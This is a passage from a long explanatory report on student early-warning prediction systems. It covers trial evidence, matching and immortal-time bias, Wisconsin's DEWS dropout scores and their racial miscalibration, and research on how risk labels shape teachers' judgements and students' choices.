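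In one district in the trial of case managers, the offer of a place raised the four-year graduation rate by 5.7 percentage points for pupils who started in 2017, an increase that was at best marginally significant, but lowered it by 8.8 points for those who started in 2018. If the district had evaluated only one of these years, it would have expanded or closed the programme depending on the year.

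### Comparisons without random assignment

Most universities support the students who seem to need it, rather than choosing them at random, and afterwards compare them with other students. This can make a useless system look effective.

The best-known case is Purdue's Course Signals, the system of red, yellow and green lights. In 2012 Purdue staff reported that students who had taken at least two courses with the lights were more likely to stay at the university than those who had taken one or none. In 2013 Michael Caulfield and Alfred Essa questioned whether the lights had contributed to this difference. Students have to stay for a while to take two such courses, so they could have taken more of them because they stayed, rather than stayed because they took more.

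Suppose 1,000 students start a degree. After one semester 100 leave, another 100 leave at the end of the year, and 800 return for a second year. Each semester, half of the students happen to take a course that uses the lights, which have no effect.

Only the 900 students who stayed for the second semester could have taken two such courses, and a quarter of them (225) did. Of these, 200 (89%) returned for the second year, compared with 600 (77%) of the 775 students who took one or none. The lights appear to have raised retention by 12 points, but only because everyone who left early is in the second group. Among students still enrolled in the second semester, 89% of each group returned.

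Immortal time bias occurs when students in one group can't have left the course during the time it took them to qualify for that group. It can affect any comparison of students who got support in week eight with students who did not, because some of those without support may have stopped studying in week four without telling anyone.

Matching is the usual way to make such comparisons fairer. Researchers try to pair each student who got support with one who did not but had similar grades, age, course and risk score, then compare their results. Exact matches are rare when there are dozens of characteristics, so researchers often combine the characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a student with that record would get support, and pair students with similar propensity scores.

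Studies that use matching and similar methods tend to report more encouraging results than the trials. Susnjak and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2025), who linked academic alerts from instructors to fewer withdrawals and higher grades, and de Oliveira (2024), who used matching to evaluate an early alert programme and found short-term gains in performance. They also cite an evaluation of an automated adviser on a Canadian biology course with about 1,000 students, where the estimated effects were small and changed with the matching method.

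Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. Suppose 100 flagged students have the same risk score and the same grades. Half are determined to continue, and 80% of them will pass. The other half have nearly given up, and 40% of them will pass. Advisers phone all 100 and reach 40 of the determined students but only 20 of the others, who are less likely to answer. Even if the calls have no effect, 67% of the students reached will pass, compared with 50% of those not reached.

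Suppose the calls have no effect. Even so, 40 of the 60 students whom advisers reach pass (67%), compared with 20 of the 40 they do not reach (50%). Matching does not reduce this 17-point gap, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the two types of student. The bias can also make good support look harmful, if advisers mostly phone the students who worry them for reasons that are not in the data.

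Susnjak and colleagues' study is one of the most careful of this kind. At Massey University in New Zealand, a model estimates every day how likely each student is to complete a degree, and a central team uses these scores to decide whom to email, text or phone. The researchers compared 1,859 students who got this support between 2022 and 2024 with similar students on the same degree who did not. In choosing the comparison group, they gave most weight to the model's score in the month before the contact. Because that score drops when a student stops logging in, this should have excluded most students who had already left. They then used a second statistical model to adjust for remaining differences between the groups.

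Supported students failed an average of 0.78 fewer courses than their matches in the year they got support (95% interval 0.17 to 1.34). The two groups did not differ significantly in courses passed or in withdrawals that year. From the start of their degrees to the end of that year, the supported students failed 3.6 fewer courses than their matches.

The second figure gives reason to doubt the first, although Susnjak and colleagues present it as further evidence of benefit. If 0.78 of the 3.6-failure difference comes from the year of support, about 2.8 must come from earlier years. Only 78 of the 1,859 students got support in more than one year, so the support can't explain this earlier difference. The supported students seem to have been failing fewer courses already, even though the matching was supposed to make the groups alike. Some or all of the 0.78 could be a continuation of that difference.

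The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain their result. The strongest they tried was an unrecorded factor that made one student's odds of getting support 2.5 times those of the other student in a matched pair, and the reduction in failed courses remained significant even then. In the example of the phone calls, the difference is larger. The odds of speaking to an adviser are 40 to 10 for determined students and 20 to 30 for the others, a ratio of six. The typical student at Massey also had only one recorded case of support. If that prevented more than half a course failure per student on average, it worked far better than the calls and advisers in the trials.

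### Why the effects are weak

Schools sometimes buy a warning system without hiring anyone to act on it. This could explain the result of the Dutch counselling trial, but not the results of MAAPS or the case-manager programme, because extra staff were the main part of both. However, many students in those trials had little contact with the extra staff. About two-thirds of the pupils offered a case manager never enrolled, and some of the 11 universities could not deliver every part of MAAPS.

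When few people take up an offer, the average across everyone offered it dilutes any benefit to those who do. The trial of case managers rules out an average gain of more than 2.5 points from the offer. Since the offer raised enrolment by roughly 37 points, pupils who joined because of it could still have gained up to about 7 points. But the best estimate for them is a loss of about 4 points, so accounting for low take-up doesn't show that the programme worked.

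Late flagging is a more promising explanation. Nottingham Trent's system raised an alert only after a student had done nothing for ten days or more, and few of these students came back to class in the following ten days. The German emails had no effect on students who were already inactive. In the one group of pupils who seemed to benefit from case managers, enrolment began at the start of ninth grade. These findings suggest that earlier warnings work better, but none of the trials tested this directly by randomly assigning students to an early or a late warning. Flagging earlier also produces more false alarms, because predictions in the first weeks are less accurate.

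Plak and colleagues suggest that staff and students don't know what to do with a warning. In the trials Athey and colleagues analysed, reminders about financial aid gave students one definite step to take, and raised applications by 6 and 12 percentage points. A warning that a student is at risk of failing gives them no particular step to take. The comparison is not quite fair, because filling in a form doesn't take the ability that passing a course like statistics does.

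*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines what the MAAPS advisers at Georgia State did after an alert. The five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a timetable or sending a student to an instructor. The researchers tested whether the choice of action was related to students' later results after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. They estimate that two out of three actions plausibly depended on information an algorithm could not have known. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

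Schechtman and colleagues stress that a test like this can't prove that the advisers' judgement helped. If their judgement did help, a system that only sends alerts leaves out most of what mattered. But advisers at the other ten universities also met their students and reviewed their degree plans, and graduation rates there did not improve.

Control students often got a lot of help too. At Nottingham Trent, 41% of the email group triggered a second alert and got an automatic phone call. At Sheffield Hallam, academic advisers learned about flagged students in both groups. Among the few MAAPS students who answered a survey in 2019, 65% of the control group reported multiple contacts with an adviser, compared with 89% of those in the programme. These trials therefore show that adding more help made little difference, but they didn't test what would happen if a university withdrew the help it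 already gives. The Open University result fits this explanation if its students had less support to begin with.

Several of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose 35% of flagged students would fail without a call, 41% answer the phone, as at Nottingham Trent, and a conversation prevents one in ten failures among those who answer. Calling all of them would then lower the failure rate by 1.4 percentage points. A trial with 2,207 students can measure a failure rate only to within about 4 points, so the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

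An effect of that size would not be unusual. Dee and colleagues cite a review of 1,942 results from education trials, in which the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations in studies of up to 100 students and 0.05 in those with at least 2,000. With a failure rate of 35%, 0.05 standard deviations is about 2.4 percentage points. A trial would need more than 30,000 flagged students to have a good chance of detecting the 1.4-point effect in the example. No single university has that many, but a state-wide system like Wisconsin's can reach that number.

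## Wisconsin's dropout warning system, studied over a decade

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to predict which of the state's middle school students would fail to graduate from high school on time. Each year group has about 65,000 students. The department later gave researchers nearly ten years of scores, models and graduation records, so more is known about DEWS than about any other public system of this kind.

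Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States, but also some of the widest racial gaps. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, which summarises the technology news outlet's 2023 reporting, gives on-time graduation rates of 94% for White students, 82% for Hispanic students and 71% for Black students. In 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million for "Every Child a Graduate", which would have sent money directly to struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, refused the money and cut nearly $800 million from public schools. The department turned to prediction as a cheaper substitute and began piloting DEWS in 2012.

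### From school records to a colour

The system used more than 40 inputs, including a student's attendance, suspensions, changes of school, and reading and maths scores. It also used race, gender, disability, and whether the family's income was low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. Other inputs described the student's year group, such as its size, average test scores and share of students who were not White. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's help page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, explains that demographic facts helped compare each student with the most similar earlier students. But according to The Markup, the department's guide to acting on the predictions did not mention that race, gender and lunch status were inputs.

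The DEWS score is the estimated chance of graduating on time, so a low score means a high risk, the reverse of Maya's risk score. Each score came with a margin of error, and the two together determined the label:

- High risk (red): score plus margin is below 0.785.
- Low risk (green): score minus margin is above 0.785.
- Moderate risk (yellow): everyone else.

The department chose a cutoff of 0.785 to get a suitable number of students in each category, but schools could set their own. The margin was about 0.03 for nearly all students, so with the department's cutoff, red usually meant a score below 0.755 and green a score above 0.815.

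Because the rule uses the margin of error, a student's label could change when the predictions became less certain. The margins for the preliminary 2016–17 scores grew after the state introduced a new exam, so more students received yellow labels and fewer received red or green ones.

Staff also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results, which gave counsellors some idea of where to start. Some of these ratings followed simple rules. For example, a student who missed more than 20 days of school was rated high risk for attendance. A red label had no legal force, unlike the grade rule in Texas. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction notes that state law defines "children at risk" separately.

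About two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, and larger and poorer districts logged on more often. In The Markup's informal survey of 80 districts, only 38% said they used the predictions. The department recommended that schools look first at students marked red. But Liu and colleagues point out that it did not prescribe what to do for these students, and that nobody systematically recorded what help they got. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" superintendent Sara Croney told The Markup.

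### How well the labels predicted graduation

Perdomo and colleagues checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Non-graduates per 1,000 students scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | under 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | 10 |
| Low risk | 83% | 97% | 25 |

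About half of the 68 students per 1,000 who did not graduate on time had therefore been labelled red. About 70% of red labels were false alarms, though The Markup puts the figure at nearly three-quarters. This error rate applies only to predictions that a student would not graduate. Most predictions were green, and nearly all of those were right. In a later essay for The Markup, two students mistakenly applied the error rate to DEWS predictions in general.

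The AUC was 0.80, so the scores ranked students fairly well. In *Of Needles and Haystacks*, Knowles (2015) had described the new system as highly accurate and estimated its AUC at 0.86.

The scores were much poorer estimates of a student's actual chance of graduating on time. The department told schools that a score of 60 out of 100 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. But in one group of White students who scored about 35, 80% graduated. Perdomo and colleagues consider this harmless overall because schools mainly use the scores to rank students. However, a counsellor who took the department's definition literally would have expected most of those students not to graduate on time.

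### Students on either side of a line

Perdomo and colleagues studied whether the labels helped by using regression discontinuity, a method that compares students just above and just below a cut-off. Comparing the graduation rates of all red and green students would not have shown this, because the red students had worse records to begin with.

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, have scores of 0.754 and 0.756. Their chances of graduating are practically the same, and one more correct answer in a maths test could have reversed their order, but Ana gets a red label and Ben a yellow one. Labelling students this close to the cutoff is almost like assigning them at random in a trial. So if students like Ana graduate more often than students like Ben, the likely reason is the red label or the help that followed it.

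The method has three steps:

1. Keep only students close to the line. Perdomo and colleagues used those within 0.01 of it, in districts that logged on at least once a year.
2. Plot graduation rates against scores, and fit one straight line to the students below the cut-off and another to those above it.
3. Extend both lines to the cut-off and measure the gap between them. If the label makes no difference, the lines should meet there, apart from chance.

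The fitted lines account for differences in scores, since even small ones can go with different graduation rates. Suppose a student's chance of graduating rises by one percentage point with each extra 0.01 in score. The red students in the sample score about 0.01 lower on average than the yellow ones, so without any help their graduation rate would be one point lower. If the red label raised their chances by 5 points, comparing the two groups' average graduation rates would show a gain of only 4 points, while the gap between the fitted lines would show the full 5.

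The comparison would be misleading if schools could push chosen students across the line, or if the two sides differed in other ways. The researchers found no sign of scores bunching on one side. Students on both sides also had similar attendance and were about equally likely to be White, to have a disability or to come from a low-income family.

These are the estimated effects on the on-time graduation rate, in percentage points:

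| Labels compared | Distance from the line | Students | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of moderate | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| High instead of moderate | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| High instead of moderate | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Moderate instead of low | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The first row is the main result. Its interval includes a small harm, no effect and a very large benefit. If the red label had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The study therefore does not show that the label raised graduation by 5 points. It also does not show that the label had no effect, which is how The Markup summarised the early results, but it does make a large harm unlikely.

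Perdomo and colleagues also give a 75% interval of 0.8 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero. But one in four intervals of this kind misses the true effect, so this is weak evidence that the label worked.

The true effect is probably smaller than 4.8 points. The estimate halves when the sample includes students up to 0.02 from the line, who are slightly less alike but nearly twice as numerous. An effect of 4.8 points would also be large for a coloured label with no extra staff. It is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, and even case managers and dedicated advisers produced no clear average gain in the randomised trials.

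DEWS was also meant to help disadvantaged students in particular, but there is no sign that it helped them more than others. The best estimates are +1.8 points for non-White students and +2.8 points for students from low-income families, both very uncertain.

The results are imprecise because fewer than 1% of the 215,000 students were close enough to the line to count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, the researchers would have needed about four times as many such students, or roughly 16 year groups instead of four.

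The estimates also apply only to students near a cutoff between colours. A student with a score of 0.20 might have gained far more from a red label, or nothing at all. Counsellors could also see the scores as well as the colours. If they noticed that Ana and Ben had almost the same score and helped both, the comparison would show no effect even though the system had helped both students.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried a second test, comparing a model built from students' records with one that also used the DEWS scores and labels. If the predictions had affected students' outcomes, adding them should have improved the forecast. They raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. But this test works only if students with the same record got different predictions, which happened only because the state rebuilt its models every year. Those differences may have been too small for the test to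 detect an effect.

### Two findings on race

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students. Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS gave White students lower scores than non-White students who were equally likely to graduate, so a school that started with the lowest scores would help the White students first. Both findings can be true of the same system, as at Virginia's community colleges.

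Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 non-White students. In each group, some are struggling and have an 80% chance of graduating on time, while the rest have a 97% chance. The struggling White students score 0.35 and the struggling non-White students 0.60, roughly the scores Perdomo and colleagues found for students with an 80% chance. Everyone else scores 0.90. The system therefore labels all the struggling students red and the others green.

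| | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling students, all red | 100 | 400 |
| Red students who graduate (false alarms) | 80 | 320 |
| Green students who graduate | 873 | 582 |
| Share of graduates who had a red label | 8% | 35% |

Non-White graduates are four times as likely as White graduates to have had a false alarm, because more of the non-White students are struggling. If counsellors have time for only 100 students and start with the lowest scores, all 100 places go to White students, although the 400 struggling non-White students need help just as much.

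As with the national college predictions, which problem is worse depends on what happens to flagged students. A school that helped every student labelled red could ignore how students were ranked, but the system would still label some non-White students yellow or green while labelling White students with the same chance of graduating red.

The error in the order was avoidable. Including race as an input had not prevented it, but when Perdomo and colleagues trained new models on Wisconsin's data, the scores matched actual graduation rates fairly well for non-White students, students with disabilities and students from low-income families.

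The use of race also raised a legal question. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, told The Markup (2023) that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout seems to be such an interest, but the argument for using race is much weaker if the state cannot show that its labels prevent any students from dropping out.

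### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needs a score for each student. They trained one model on all their data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per student. They then compared the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, out of about 40,000 kept for testing. Of the students flagged by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those flagged by the school and district model.

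The full model is better at finding students who will not graduate. Its list of 4,400 students (11% of 40,000) would include about 1,720 of them, compared with 1,410 on the school-based model's list. Its AUC is also about 0.08 higher, a larger gain than more complex models usually bring in the studies of university courses. But the school-based list is about as accurate as the red labels Wisconsin actually used, since nearly 70% of red students graduated too.

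The case for choosing schools depends mainly on the assumption that the help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same amount. If that amount is 5 percentage points, helping 4,400 students produces 220 extra graduates, whichever list the state uses. The state would only need to avoid students who are almost certain to graduate, because their chances cannot rise by the full 5 points. The school-based list includes no such students, since even the full model gives no one on it a chance above 85%.

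If the help instead prevents one in eight of the expected failures, the full model's list produces about 215 extra graduates and the school-based list about 176. But students on the school-based list have better attendance and test scores, so they may be closer to graduating and respond better to help. The reminders about financial aid, for example, worked best for students in the middle. Perdomo and colleagues could not test this, because their records do not show what help anyone received.

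Choosing schools has practical advantages. The state needs less personal data, can explain its choices easily, and can act as soon as children start school. It can also pay for things that can't be given to just one student, such as smaller classes or better buildings. The 2011 plan to send money to struggling districts followed much the same logic.

The main drawback of the school-based list is that it overlooks struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the students in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not on the list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-funded schools, where staff have fewer at-risk students and more time for each.

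Targeting schools works in Wisconsin because students there are so segregated by income and race. Most students in the same school have similar predicted chances of graduating, even when the model uses their individual records. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. At those five schools, over 90% of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, and more than two-thirds are Black or Hispanic. Perdomo and colleagues think the results may carry over to similar states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but warn against applying them to places as different as New York City.

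Theoretical work supports the link with inequality. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt model a choice between targeting people by individual predictions and targeting them by averages for units such as schools or hospitals. Individual predictions do better only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. (Abebe and Hardt also worked on the Wisconsin study.) *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) offers the intuition that knowing which unit a person belongs to helps more when the units are more unequal.

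But segregation alone does not make targeting neighbourhoods as effective as targeting individual properties. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, studied visits to homes at risk of eviction in and around St. Louis, one of America's most segregated cities. For St. Louis County, they assumed that a visit cuts the risk of eviction by 30% and set a budget that would cover every property in three neighbourhoods. They estimated that visiting whole neighbourhoods would prevent 12 evictions, while choosing properties individually would prevent 67.

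One reason for the difference is that few properties were at high risk even in the worst areas, so canvassers who knocked on every door wasted most of their visits. By contrast, about 30% of students in Wisconsin's five weakest high schools fail to graduate on time. Mashiat and colleagues also point out that Shirali's model assumes staff already know who is doing best and can leave them out. That is more realistic for teachers than for canvassers who have never met the tenants.

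A state could also spend its money on helping more students instead of predicting more accurately which ones need help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compare these options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), using a mathematical model and data on German jobseekers. They find that an agency usually reaches more of the worst-off by adding places than by a similar improvement in prediction, unless its predictions are almost useless or almost perfect.

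Wisconsin is a less clear case. Helping students labelled yellow as well as those labelled red would require 60 more places per 1,000 students and reach about 10 more who won't graduate. Replacing the red labels with a list from Perdomo and colleagues' full model would reach about 10 more without any extra places. However, they trained and tested that model on students from the same year groups, so it would probably do worse on new year groups. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' guarantee for extra places does not cover Wisconsin, where there are already more red labels than students who fail to graduate.

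### Reactions and withdrawal

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at Cudahy High School near Milwaukee, learned about DEWS from a reporter. In their essay for The Markup, both object to the system's use of race. Newton, who had three jobs and was president of the school's Black Student Union, writes that the words "high risk" do not motivate students to graduate. Townsend would rather the state used its predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas, such as the schools she had attended in the north of Milwaukee. Perdomo and colleagues propose something similar.

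Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup that such labels meant "you're not even giving them a chance". She credited her success to people who had given her a second chance. The Markup interviewed only a few students, so their comments don't show how many others feel the same. Staff in the Cudahy district said they had not known about the predictions, so a red label probably made little difference to how teachers there treated students.

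The state defended the system at first. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin in May 2023, the department said that DEWS used the past to predict the future so that schools could support students who might need it. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems", and that the racism lay in society and the education system. That racism could explain why more Black students had red labels, but not why White students got lower scores than non-White students with the same graduation rate, which was an error in the model. According to The Markup, the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

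On 12 October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from school dashboards. In a letter to district administrators, the department called this a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. It did not mention race or the research in the letter, and it told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropout. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that the data were unavailable and that it was "evaluating the future" of the system.

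Graduation rates have since risen. In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. This does not show that schools can do without DEWS, because most of those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running. The first students to go without a score in all four grades it covered will not finish high school until 2030.

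## How labels change the way teachers judge and treat students

Staff in Cudahy did not know about the flags, but most early warning systems depend on staff looking at them. Critics fear that seeing a flag can lead a teacher to help cause the failure it predicts. Maya's statistics teacher, for example, might see the amber mark beside her name, expect less of her, and spend less time on her questions or give her easier problems. She might then learn less, or sense that he has given up on her, and fail a course she would have passed. Her failure would make the flag look correct and go into the data for next year's model.

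A risk score can lead a teacher to give a student less time, even if the teacher doesn't think badly of that student. In an interview for *Lost in Translation* (2022), a paper on machine learning in education, an assistant professor suggested that a teacher who saw raw risk scores "might allocate more of their limited time to other students". A teacher with one free hour and two students who need help may think it sensible to help the one who seems more likely to pass.

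Hardly any studies follow every step from a student being flagged as at risk to that student failing. Most test one or two steps, and the oldest tested what happens when teachers expect more of a child.

### The Pygmalion experiment

*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* describes an experiment at a Californian elementary school (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968). In May 1964, teachers gave their pupils an ordinary intelligence test, which the researchers had disguised as a new Harvard test for predicting intellectual growth. At the end of a staff meeting in September, the researchers casually named about 20% of the children, roughly five in each class, as likely to make unusual progress that year. They had picked these children using a table of random numbers, so at the start the children differed from their classmates only in what their teachers believed about them.

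By the end of the school year, the children labelled as spurters had gained more IQ points than the other children, mainly in first and second grade. Teachers also described them as happier, more curious and more likely to succeed in life. The teachers did not seem to have given the spurters more time. In classes where the spurters gained most, the other children gained more too. The spurters also improved more in reasoning than in verbal ability, although extra conversation should have helped verbal ability most. Rosenthal and Jacobson guessed that teachers had conveyed their hopes through tone of voice, facial expression and posture.

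The teachers' opinions of the children who had not been singled out are more worrying for a flagged student who starts to improve. The more IQ points these children gained, the less favourably their teachers rated them, especially in the low-ability classes. But the experiment can't show what a warning would do, because Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers only high expectations, to avoid the danger of teachers expecting some children to do badly.

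Critics also doubted the gains themselves. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five spurters whose IQ scores rose from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. With about five spurters in each of 18 classes, these five would add about 5 points to the spurters' average gain. Without them, the difference between the spurters and the other children disappears.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no effect. About a third of all attempts to show such effects succeeded. Critics took this as proof that the effect was unreliable, while supporters replied that chance alone would produce a positive result only about 5% of the time.

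Later reviews mostly supported a modest effect of teachers' expectations. Raudenbush (1984) cites one in which high expectations raised achievement by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, but IQ by only 0.16. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* concludes that the original effects, even taken at face value, were "weak, fragile, and fleeting".

### Accurate expectations

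In these experiments, researchers misled teachers on purpose. Normally, a teacher expects little of a student because the student has done badly so far, and the student may continue to do badly whatever the teacher thinks. To test whether the expectation itself affects the student's later results, researchers ask teachers for their expectations early in the year, then compare students with similar earlier results, backgrounds and motivation whose teachers expected different things of them.

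Jussim reports that in most such studies, when a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation lower, the student's later achievement is about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower. Suppose the standard deviation of marks in Maya's course is 15 points, and an amber flag lowers her teacher's expectation by half a standard deviation. Maya would then lose about 1 mark. Most students would barely notice this, but it could fail someone who was heading for exactly 40%.

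Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and students' later achievement to the accuracy of those expectations, and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecies. Jussim and Harber (2005) came to a similar view in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a review of 35 years of research. They found that self-fulfilling prophecies typically have small effects, which may fade over time instead of building up. They left open whether these prophecies do more harm than good overall.

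The accuracy of teachers' expectations explains only about half of the link between those expectations and students' grades. Expectations predict the grades teachers award better than they predict standardised test scores, probably because teachers mark the same work more generously when they think well of the student. In early warning systems, the teacher who sees the flag often also marks the exam. A flagged student could therefore fail because of harsher marking, without having learned any less, and the university would count the flag as a correct prediction.

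When teachers predict students' grades accurately, it can easily look as if their expectations influenced the grades. For *Faculty expectations and academic achievement*, Andrade-Ubidia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 476 first-year students and 30 of their teachers in Ecuador. Each extra point on the scale of teachers' expectations went with an average grade 1.18 points higher, which they consider substantial evidence for the Pygmalion effect. But they collected their survey data only once, when the teachers may already have known who was doing well.

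There are reasons to think that risk flags could have larger effects than the average expectation:

- Expectations matter more when students are new to a school, and when teachers don't know them yet. Early warning systems often flag students at exactly this time.
- Some of the largest effects found so far were among Black students, poorer students and students with a history of low achievement. Models often flag these groups more than others.
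- Diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" influence teachers strongly, presumably because they seem scientific. A computer's risk score may carry similar authority.

However, Jussim says the best evidence is that high expectations help students more than low ones harm them. The trials also suggest that flags are unlikely to do severe harm on average. If flags regularly made teachers give up on students, those given red labels in Wisconsin and those at the 37 American high schools that adopted a warning system should have done worse than their comparison groups, but they did not. These averages could still hide harm to some students if the flags helped others.

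### Experiments on parts of the chain

A poor report on a student can affect how teachers judge her other work. In an online experiment in Germany, 28 teachers and 79 student teachers read two reports about the same invented pupil and graded each subject from 0 to 15. The first report was randomly chosen to describe weak, average or strong work, while the second always described average work in a different subject. Participants gave lower grades for the second subject after reading a weak first report and higher grades after reading a strong one. The effect was small and partly reasonable, since pupils who do badly in one subject often do badly in others, but the task was to grade each subject on its own.

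*When policy and psychology meet* (Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond, 2020) examines a label that teachers apply themselves, "troublemaker". It builds on earlier experiments in which teachers read about two incidents of misbehaviour by an invented pupil. Teachers who thought the pupil was Black were more likely to see him as a troublemaker and the incidents as a pattern, and chose harsher punishments, particularly after the second incident. Whatever the pupil's race, teachers who saw him as a troublemaker wanted to punish him more severely. These experiments support the idea that a negative view of a student can lead to harsher treatment, but the teachers only imagined the pupil and the punishment.

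*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers defer to a computer's judgement. In this experiment in Greece, 1,339 teachers each marked a piece of student work after seeing a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily see that the suggested mark was wrong. Half of the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. Teachers were told at random that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

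| Suggested mark | Average error, mark "from a colleague" | Average error, mark "from AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less if they thought the marks came from AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the error was 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. The AI label had no clear effect on corrections to overly generous marks, though that estimate is much less precise.

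The evidence that teachers defer to harsh AI marks is more convincing than the explanation for why they do. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers let these marks stand mainly because they considered the AI competent, but they also report that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones, whether the mark was harsh or generous. Teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so the ratings can't establish why they chose their marks.

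A risk flag is also an unfavourable computer judgement, but it is harder to check than a mark. The Greek teachers had the correct answers, while nobody in week four knows whether Maya will pass. This could make teachers rely on the flag more or trust it less. Many of the teachers who voiced reservations about AI grading worried that it would overlook individual circumstances. One asked whether it could take account of a student's absence through illness. Maya's adviser might likewise remember that she missed her quiz because she was ill.

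A trial registered in 2026 should come closer to an early warning system. Teachers see an invented student's absences, average grade and a class disruptiveness rank that is randomly set high or low. They then grade a piece of the student's work and say whether they would encourage the student to apply for a competitive degree. Next, the researchers reveal the student's academic rank, also randomly set high or low, and let teachers change their answers. The researchers last revised their plan in May 2026 and don't seem to have published results yet. A related trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), randomly assigns names to identical student work to study how AI tools affect biased grading.

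No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether instructors see a student's risk label and then recorded how they judge or treat that student. In the Dutch counselling trial, the university varied whether counsellors had risk information, but the published results concern dropout and academic performance. As *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, education trials tend to randomise students or classes even when the aim is to change what a teacher or counsellor decides. A university could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by asking instructors to mark the same essays with and without an amber flag beside the student's name, then comparing their marks and comments.

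### When students see the label

A label can also affect students without changing what their teachers think. Two natural experiments compare students just above and just below a cutoff, the method used to study Wisconsin's labels.

The economists Jason Lindo, Nicholas Sanders and Philip Oreopoulos studied academic probation at a large Canadian university that warned students when their first-year grades fell below a set average. Probation prompted some students just below the cutoff to leave, but those who returned got better grades than similar students who had narrowly avoided it. Overall, probation lowered graduation rates, particularly among students who had done best in high school. Students on probation can face suspension if they don't improve, so a private flag might have a much weaker effect.

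John Papay, Richard Murnane and John Willett studied the labels that American pupils receive with their state test scores, such as "Proficient" or "Advanced". Low-income pupils in cities who had just earned a better label were more likely to go to college than those who had just missed it, although their scores were almost identical. The effect was strongest among pupils who had not been planning to attend a four-year college. A label can therefore change a major decision, at least for students who are unsure of their prospects. The study did not test whether calling such students "at risk" would put them off college, since it compared labels for better and worse results on a test that everyone took.

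Accurate bad news can help an overconfident student. In one university trial, students learned how their results compared with those of others. Those who had overestimated their standing improved, while those who had underestimated it may have done worse. But students can respond to a warning by aiming lower. In experiments with nearly 25,000 students on three campuses, coaching made some realise that good grades would take more work, and they lowered their expectations instead of studying more.

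EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018) reports that one student who learned she was at risk took it as "a sign from God" that she did not belong in school, and left. Milliron, whose company had studied early warning systems at several colleges, told EdSurge that their messages had helped at some colleges but had an "almost double-digit negative impact" at others. He advised colleges to test the wording and to write to students when they do well, too.

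### Stigma produced by algorithms

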